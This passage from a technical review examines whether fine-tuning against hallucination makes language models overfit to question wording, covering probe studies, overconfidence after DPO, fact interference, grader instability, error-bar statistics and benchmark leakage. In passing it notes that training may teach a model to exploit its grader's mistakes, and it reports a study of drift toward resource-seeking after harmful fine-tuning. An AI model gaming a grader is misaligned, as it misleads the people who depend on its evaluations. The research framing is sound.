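*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the opposite. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of a model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to tell the copies' activations apart. Across five models, the AUC was nearly 1 on the original questions and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. The probe may have been detecting which copy the activations came from rather than whether an answer was true, because a control probe could separate two copies almost perfectly even when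 their training data had nothing to do with honesty. Surprisingly, the main probe still scored at least 0.91 on questions from entirely different subjects, so something other than wording may have changed in the paraphrase test.

### From representation to answer

A model can represent whether a negated statement is true and still answer wrongly. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave six base models negated statements about which country a city is in. Linear probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six. Laubrock also scored the models' own answers on a scale where 0 is chance, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means the answers tend to be backwards. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.80 and Apertus 8B scored −0.88. After SFT, OLMo's score rose to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54 while the probes stayed at the maximum, so training had taught both models to use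 information they already had.

The same kind of training can also teach a model a rule that holds only for some texts. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on general conversations plus 2,000 news texts, each correctly labelled as written by a person or by an AI, and trained other copies with random labels as a control.

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
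| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

The model got much better at judging articles and summaries, but its judgements of chat messages became worse than chance. The features that distinguish AI-written news apparently don't distinguish AI-written chat in the same way. This is a change in the type of text rather than a rewording, but it shows why a probe can't rule out overfitting. The activations may still contain the right information after the model has learned to base its answer on a cue that works only on texts like those in the training set.

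*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the pattern of activations associated with truth was very similar in base and post-trained models, while the pattern associated with refusal differed. A model's representation of truth may therefore come mostly from pretraining, and its tendency to refuse to answer from later training.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A model can learn to decline the questions it would get wrong only if something inside it distinguishes them from the ones it would get right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a difference exists for some hallucinations but not others.

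An unassociated hallucination is a guess with little connection to the subject of the question. For example, a model might answer that the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in Portland. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading link. If a model outputs that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using the same real connection between him and the city that lets it answer correctly that he studied there.

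To sort real errors into these two kinds, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They then stopped each model from using the person's name when it produced its answer, and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

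Llama's activations for associated errors looked much like those for correct answers. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the prompt using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. In the early layers, the similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 (of 32), it had dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because information about each person had moved the activations in different directions. Among unassociated errors, it was still about 0.5. A probe distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but its AUC for associated errors was only 0.69. Some of this difference arises because the researchers had already sorted the errors by how much they relied on the name.

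The researchers then fine-tuned Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On questions about new people, it refused 82% of the unassociated group but only 28% of the associated group, no more than the 29.5% it refused of those it had originally answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead worked badly even for that type of error, with Llama refusing 33% of associated and 23.5% of unassociated cases.

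Wording can't explain these failures, because every question used one of the same four templates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". When the tuned model gives a false name for a famous person's father, it may have had no internal sign that the answer was wrong, though a developer might suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Associated errors are more common for well-known people, making up 14% of answers about the most viewed subjects on Wikipedia, compared with 1% for the least viewed.

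The 82% might not hold for new question templates, which Cheang and colleagues didn't test. They suggest that activations for unassociated errors cluster together because little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, leaving mostly features of the shared template. If the model learned to refuse when it detected that cluster, a different phrasing might shift the activations, and the model might no longer refuse.

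### Confident errors after post-training

Some systems screen out doubtful answers by checking the probability the model gave them. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that post-training makes this check much less reliable. They asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 trivia questions and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They defined confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities (1 divided by its perplexity).

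| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of that increase is because the tuned models were confident more often in general, including when they were right. The last column, calculated from the researchers' counts, adjusts for this and still shows a 3- to 10-fold rise.

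The tuned models also received their questions in a chat format, while the base models did not. When Huang and colleagues gave both versions the same plain prompt, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. They conclude that the changed weights explain most of the effect. That seems wrong, because by their own counts dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The chat format evidently had a large effect on how confident the models were in wrong answers.

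When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, 68% of these errors kept recurring with the same false name. Agreement between repeated answers, which is commonly used to detect hallucination, had an AUC of 0.78 in the base models but only 0.51 in the tuned ones.

The researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into word scores as if that layer were the last, to see where the confidence arises. In Mistral 7B, the gap between the top two words' scores stayed near zero for about 85% of the layers and then grew to more than 4. A gap of 4 makes the top word about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. The gap followed the same path for right and wrong answers. Some similarity was inevitable because the researchers had selected both groups for high final confidence, but the result fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that some errors look like real recall.

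Huang and colleagues blame the DPO loss, which always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, even when the model has no knowledge to justify it. Their remedy caps the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\min\left(\beta m,\; M_{\max}\right)\right)\right]$$

As in the F-DPO formula, $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios. The ceiling $M_{\max}$ is at most 3.8, and lower if the frozen copy of the model gave uncertain predictions for the prompt. Once $\beta m$ reaches the ceiling, widening the gap no longer lowers the loss. F-DPO instead requires a very wide gap between true and false answers, so its remaining errors may be unusually confident, which would be worth checking.

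The cap mainly prevents damage from long training. The tuned Mistral 7B began with 1,615 confident errors. After one pass through the preference data, it made 1,630 with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the cap, or 2.4% fewer. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with ordinary DPO and 1,559 with the cap, or 35% fewer, and the capped model was also more accurate (47.6% against 43.8%). But the capped model still made most of the errors it started with. Methods that don't change the weights did little better on a Llama model, removing at most 8% of confident errors when they had to keep 97% of the correct answers.

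### New facts that damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts it used to get right. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 questions it had always answered correctly and 8,000 it had never answered correctly. They tested it on other questions it had always answered correctly. Accuracy on the test questions reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only facts the model already got right, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

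To find the cause, the researchers invented up to a million places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million realistic names, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it never fell by more than 4, although the model learned as many facts. In a smaller test with 10,000 places, the researchers made some names partly realistic. The loss of accuracy grew steadily as the model's activations for the new names became more similar to those for real cities. The problem is therefore interference between similar facts, not a lack of room for new ones.

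Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which a step of training on a new place changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\; k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the model's internal representations of the two places. The vectors $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the output directions for answer $y$ and for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two representations. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, because it represents the two names similarly. Overlap also appeared in the earlier approximation for reworded prompts, where it helped an improvement spread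 from one phrasing to another, but here it spreads an error from one fact to its neighbours.

The researchers tested two remedies. The first updates only the attention layers, which pass information between words. The second, self-distillation, penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved early in training.

| Training | New facts learned | Known facts retained |
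|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | – | 96% |
| Known and new facts | 95% | 78% |
| Known and new facts, attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, self-distillation | at least 93% | 91% |

Attention-only training suits a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour without teaching it facts, which is the usual aim in training against hallucination. Both remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation did not make the answers less helpful, but attention-only training slightly reduced the gain in helpfulness.

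Kaplan and colleagues' memory model suggests how interference could be mistaken for overfitting, though they didn't test reworded questions. It predicts that a fact is easier to lose if the right answer was only slightly ahead of its rivals before training. That lead may be large under one phrasing and small under another. If the prediction also applies to phrasings, interference would make the model lose the right answer first under the phrasing with the smaller lead. The wording gap would then widen after training, even though the model had not learned to rely on the wording of its training prompts.

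## How to test for overfitting

A developer who still has the untuned model can test the critics' charge directly, by checking whether training helped as much on reworded questions as on the original ones. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save a copy of the model just before the training against hallucination begins.
2. Collect questions from the training data, plus unseen questions in the same style and on the same topics. Add a third set on new topics.
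3. Write several rewordings of every question.
4. Have people check a sample of the rewordings for equivalence.
5. Run both models on every version of every question.
6. Compare the gain on the original wording with the gain on the rewordings.

Testers should choose the rewordings before running either model. If they search for rewordings that the tuned model gets wrong, they will find its weak spots but miss the untuned model's, which makes training look worse than it was. Faghih and colleagues also discarded any rewording that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, which removes versions that differ only in punctuation or a word or two.

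Both models need the same instructions and settings in step 5. The gains reported for RoParQ and Abstain-R1 are hard to interpret because the tuned models received a more helpful prompt.

### The comparison

Let $U$ be the untuned model's score and $T$ the tuned model's. The two gains are

$$G_{\text{orig}} = T_{\text{orig}} - U_{\text{orig}}, \qquad G_{\text{rew}} = T_{\text{rew}} - U_{\text{rew}}$$

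and the change in the wording gap is the difference between them:

$$(T_{\text{orig}} - T_{\text{rew}}) - (U_{\text{orig}} - U_{\text{rew}}) = G_{\text{orig}} - G_{\text{rew}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains two versions of a model by different methods and tests them on 1,000 unseen questions, each with five rewordings. Each version's reworded score is its average score across the rewordings.

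| Model (invented) | Original | Reworded | Wording gap | Gain on original | Gain on reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60% | 54% | 6 points | – | – |
| Tuned model A | 80% | 73% | 7 points | 20 points | 19 points |
| Tuned model B | 80% | 58% | 22 points | 20 points | 4 points |

Nearly all of model A's improvement transfers to the rewordings, and its wording gap grows by only 1 point. Only a fifth of model B's improvement transfers, and its gap grows by 16 points, so it has overfitted to wording. Model A still fails on 27% of the rewordings and model B on 42%, so a critic could easily collect embarrassing examples from either.

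The developer should count both the answers that became right and those that became wrong, because Model B's 4-point gain is a net figure. It could mean that 4% of answers to the reworded questions became right and none became wrong, or that 12% became right and 8% became wrong. Errors on reworded questions that the untuned model answered correctly would suggest that training did damage, such as the interference between similar facts that Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues found, and not just that the gain failed to carry over to rewordings.

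Comparing results on training questions with results on unseen ones helps show what a model like B has learned. If it improves on unseen questions in the training style but not on rewordings, it has probably learned to respond to that style. If it improves only on the exact training questions, it has memorised their answers, and its failure on unseen questions has little to do with wording.

### Controls

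Each of these controls rules out a particular wrong conclusion.

A model can overfit to one generator's rewordings, so the test rewordings should come from a generator that the developer did not use in training. That generator should also not be the model under test. In Yu and colleagues' trial, Qwen3 8B answered its own rewordings more accurately than those from other generators. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used the same two small models to reword science questions and to answer them, which could have made the rewordings unusually easy.

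Faulty rewordings can make a model look overfitted, and comparing it with the untuned model only partly corrects for this. Suppose 15% of the rewordings change the meaning and both models' answers to them count as wrong. A true gain of 20 points would then appear as 17 on the reworded questions, and the wording gap would seem to widen by 3 points. In the studies described earlier, human reviewers rejected between 11% and 32% of the rewordings that an automatic checker had accepted. If the sample in step 4 has a similar error rate, people should check every rewording.

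The test should use a different grader from the one that supplied the reward or chose the training pairs, because training may teach the model to exploit that grader's mistakes. Mask-DPO's gain was much smaller under FActScore than under its own detector. The grader also should not rely on exact matching, for the reasons Hua and colleagues give.

For long answers, the developer should report the number of correct claims and the number of false claims, as well as the percentage correct. Otherwise, a model that has only learned to write less will appear to have improved in factual knowledge.

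A test should pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones, as PFaithBench does, to catch a model that has simply started declining to answer more often. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) shows how easily this can happen, though with prompts instead of training. The study inserted invented facts into long texts adapted from Balzac's novels and asked models about them, with and without an instruction to admit when the text lacked the answer. The instruction raised ChatGPT-5-mini's score for avoiding fabrication from 74.1% to 89.8%, but lowered its success at finding facts that were in the text from 96.4% to 90.3%. With the longest texts, the drop was from 89% to 72%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a much better trade-off, gaining 4.5 points on avoiding fabrication and losing 0.7 on finding facts.

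The developer should report worst-case scores as well as averages, because an average can hide unstable answers. The worst-case comparison should use the same number of rewordings for both models. Asking the original question as many times as there are rewordings can also help show how many failures come from random variation.

Another useful control is a copy of the model that has had a similar amount of fine-tuning for a different purpose. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on medical answers, some of them harmful, and compared each with a copy trained only on correct answers to the same questions. Any difference between the copies came from the harmful content, because both had received the same amount of training. In a hallucination test, the control copy could train on the same prompts with answers chosen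 regardless of accuracy. A control like this produced about half of one model's gain in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*.

Kaplan's results are also a reason to test with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan measured how often Qwen3.5 9B turned down resources or influence that its task did not require. After training in which 75% of the answers were harmful, the model did this only 1 point less often than the control when it reasoned first, but 30 points less often when it did not. Reasoning might hide overfitting to wording in the same way, though Kaplan didn't test this.

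### How steady the graders are

Judge models are sensitive to wording too. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, presenting each item with two versions of the instructions. One version might ask whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". The study also repeated each version unchanged to subtract the judges' ordinary inconsistency from the effect of rewording.

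| Judging task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the response people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

These averages exclude judges whose verdicts changed too often when the instructions stayed the same. Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and after accounting for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show an effect larger than 2 points only for coherence and factuality. On factuality, Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time with unchanged instructions and 88.4% with reworded ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash was much steadier, at 99.2% and 97.6%. The researchers tested no OpenAI models, and no independent reviewer checked that the two versions of the instructions were equivalent.

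Much of the problem with coherence came from the rating scale. When the researchers reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Grading answers as correct, false or declined should therefore be more reliable than scoring them out of five or ten.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's output) to zero cut the share of verdicts that differed from the majority to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

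Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. That may overstate the effect of wording, because some close verdicts would have changed if the same instructions had been run again. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality and randomized their order, both of which make verdicts more likely to change. On knowledge questions, fewer than 5% of verdicts changed.

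Checking a short answer against a known correct one is easier than either of these tasks. When Hua and colleagues switched from a Gemini judge to a GPT judge on school science questions, average accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for six of their seven models and by 0.8 points for the seventh.

Random grading errors make a gain look smaller. If a grader gives the wrong verdict on a fraction $e$ of answers, whether right or wrong, the measured gain is

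$$G_{\text{measured}} = (1 - 2e)\,G_{\text{true}}$$

With $e = 0.05$, model B's gains of 20 and 4 points would appear as 18 and 3.6. Both shrink by the same proportion, so these errors don't create false evidence of overfitting. Errors that depend on the question's wording are more dangerous. A simple precaution is to always show the grader the original question and the reference answer, whichever version the model received.

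Researchers disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that differences between judges were the largest source of uncertainty in a set of safety ratings. Ordinary standard errors, which ignore these differences, were 53–70% too small across two applications. Adding more questions does not fix this. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions roughly halved the standard error, at nine times the cost. But Kaplan found that the judge accounted for only 2–16% of the variability.

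The two results are compatible because Messing compared different judges, while Kaplan measured how often one judge changed its verdict. Kaplan also compared models before and after training, and a judge that is equally harsh on both doesn't affect the difference between them. Comparing gains has the same advantage, so two or three judges from different companies should be enough. If they disagree about which gain is larger, people should grade the disputed answers.

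### Uncertainty and sample size

The wording gap may widen by a few points by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, because both tend to find the same questions hard. The same approach works for a difference between gains. For each question $i$, compute

$$d_i = (t_i - u_i) - (t'_i - u'_i)$$

where $t_i$ and $u_i$ are the tuned and untuned models' scores on the original wording, and $t'_i$ and $u'_i$ are their average scores on its rewordings. Suppose the untuned model gets the original question wrong and one of five rewordings right, and the tuned model gets the original and four rewordings right. Then $d_i = (1 - 0) - (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.4$.

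The average of these values, $\bar{d}$, is the change in the wording gap. Its standard error and 95% range are

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{sd}(d)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar{d} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

where $n$ is the number of questions and $\text{sd}(d)$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. If the standard deviation is 0.5, which is plausible for questions marked right or wrong, 1,000 questions give a standard error of 1.6 points. The change in model A's gap is then 1 point, with a range from −2 to 4, and the change in model B's is 16 points, with a range from 13 to 19. Only B's range excludes zero.

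Here $n$ is 1,000, not 5,000, because the five rewordings of a question are not independent. Questions about the same passage aren't independent either. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

Even when the range includes zero, part of the gain may not have transferred. Kaplan suggests also reporting how large an effect could remain undetected, using a 90% range. For model A, that range runs from about −1.6 to 3.6 points, so any overfitting is probably small. With only 100 questions, the range would run from about −7 to 9 points, and almost half of the 20-point gain might have failed to transfer.

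Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the test needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\text{sd}(d)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5-point difference and a standard deviation of 0.5, this comes to $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.0025 \approx 780$ questions. A standard deviation of 0.4 would require about 500 and one of 0.7 about 1,500, so it is worth running a small pilot study first to estimate it. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take four times as many questions. Many of the experiments in earlier sections used fewer than 200 test prompts, and a test with 100 questions could reliably detect only changes of about 14 points or more.

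Asking each question several times helps when a model's answers vary at random. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, because that changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

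Developers can check these methods by running an unchanged model twice. Kaplan did this in 40 set-ups, with 30 questions and six phrasings of each. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% range for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, about as often as expected by chance. A developer who tests many models or subjects will also get a few false alarms. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that corrects for this, handles related questions and estimates sample sizes.

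None of these ranges covers variation between training runs. To measure that, the developer has to repeat the training with a different random seed.

### Benchmarks that models have memorised

Public test questions are risky to use in this experiment because a model may have seen them before. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives evidence of this from four recent base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its options and correct answer, although none of it was in the prompt.

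ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu, reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last. This adjustment is harsh because the model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. All four models reproduced 0.3% or less of TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but a model can know a question without reciting it.

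Memorisation can distort the comparison of gains in either direction. Suppose the untuned model has memorised the test and scores 95% on the original wording and 60% on rewordings. Training can then add at most 5 points to the first score but up to 40 to the second, so a method that overfits may appear to transfer well. If instead the test questions leaked into the fine-tuning data, the tuned model will improve mainly on the original wording, and a method that normally transfers well will appear to overfit.

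Some researchers reword benchmarks to detect memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU exam questions reworded by GPT-4o. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the reworded ones, and to 54.5% on another version that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the drops as a sign of memorisation.

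The evidence for that is weak. Two of the six models did better on the rewordings, and GPT-4o, which had written the rewordings, improved the most, from 58.8% to 67.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, so something probably went wrong when the researchers collected or read its answers. With 100 questions, a drop of 5 or 10 points in one model could also be due to chance.

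Even a reliable drop in scores may have a cause other than overfitting. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, all 13 models did worse on reworded GSM8K problems, by 3.3 to 6.4 points on average, while no model lost more than 2.4 points on SimpleQA. The models may have memorised GSM8K, or rewording may make long mathematics problems harder to follow. Testing a model whose training data certainly excluded GSM8K would help to separate these explanations.

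*LastingBench* (2025) combines ordinary rewordings with questions changed to contradict the original. A model that still gives the original answer to a contradictory question is probably relying on memory rather than struggling with the phrasing. *From Small to Large* (2026) checks which medical exam questions a model can reconstruct, without rewording them. Twelve models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, and 14.5 points higher without the answer options. However, those questions may also cover better-known facts.

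A model can pass a rewording test despite having memorised the answers. *LogitTrace* (2025) shows a model that solved a problem in its original wording and in a reworded version, and still produced the correct answer with full working when the problem was reduced to a few keywords. Training data may also contain reworded copies of a benchmark. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that existing filters miss these copies and that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on them can reach very high scores.

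The safest choice is therefore to write new questions about old facts. The facts should be old enough that the untuned model could have learned them, and the developer should keep the questions private until the test is over.

### Reading the results

More than one of the explanations below can apply to the same model. For example, a tuned model might decline to answer too often and also be less accurate on new topics, so the developer should compare the results with every row.

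| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain is large on the original wording and small on rewordings of the same questions, so the wording gap widens. | Overfitting to wording |
| On familiar topics the gains are similar for both wordings. On new topics they are small for both. | Weak transfer to new topics |
| The model gives fewer false answers but declines more answerable questions, and it is no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. | A general shift towards declining |
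| The tuned model fails on many rewordings, but the untuned model failed on at least as many and the wording gap has not widened. | Fragility already present before training |
| The gains on unseen questions are similar for both wordings, the number of correct facts holds steady or rises, and the model declines mainly when it should. | Real improvement |
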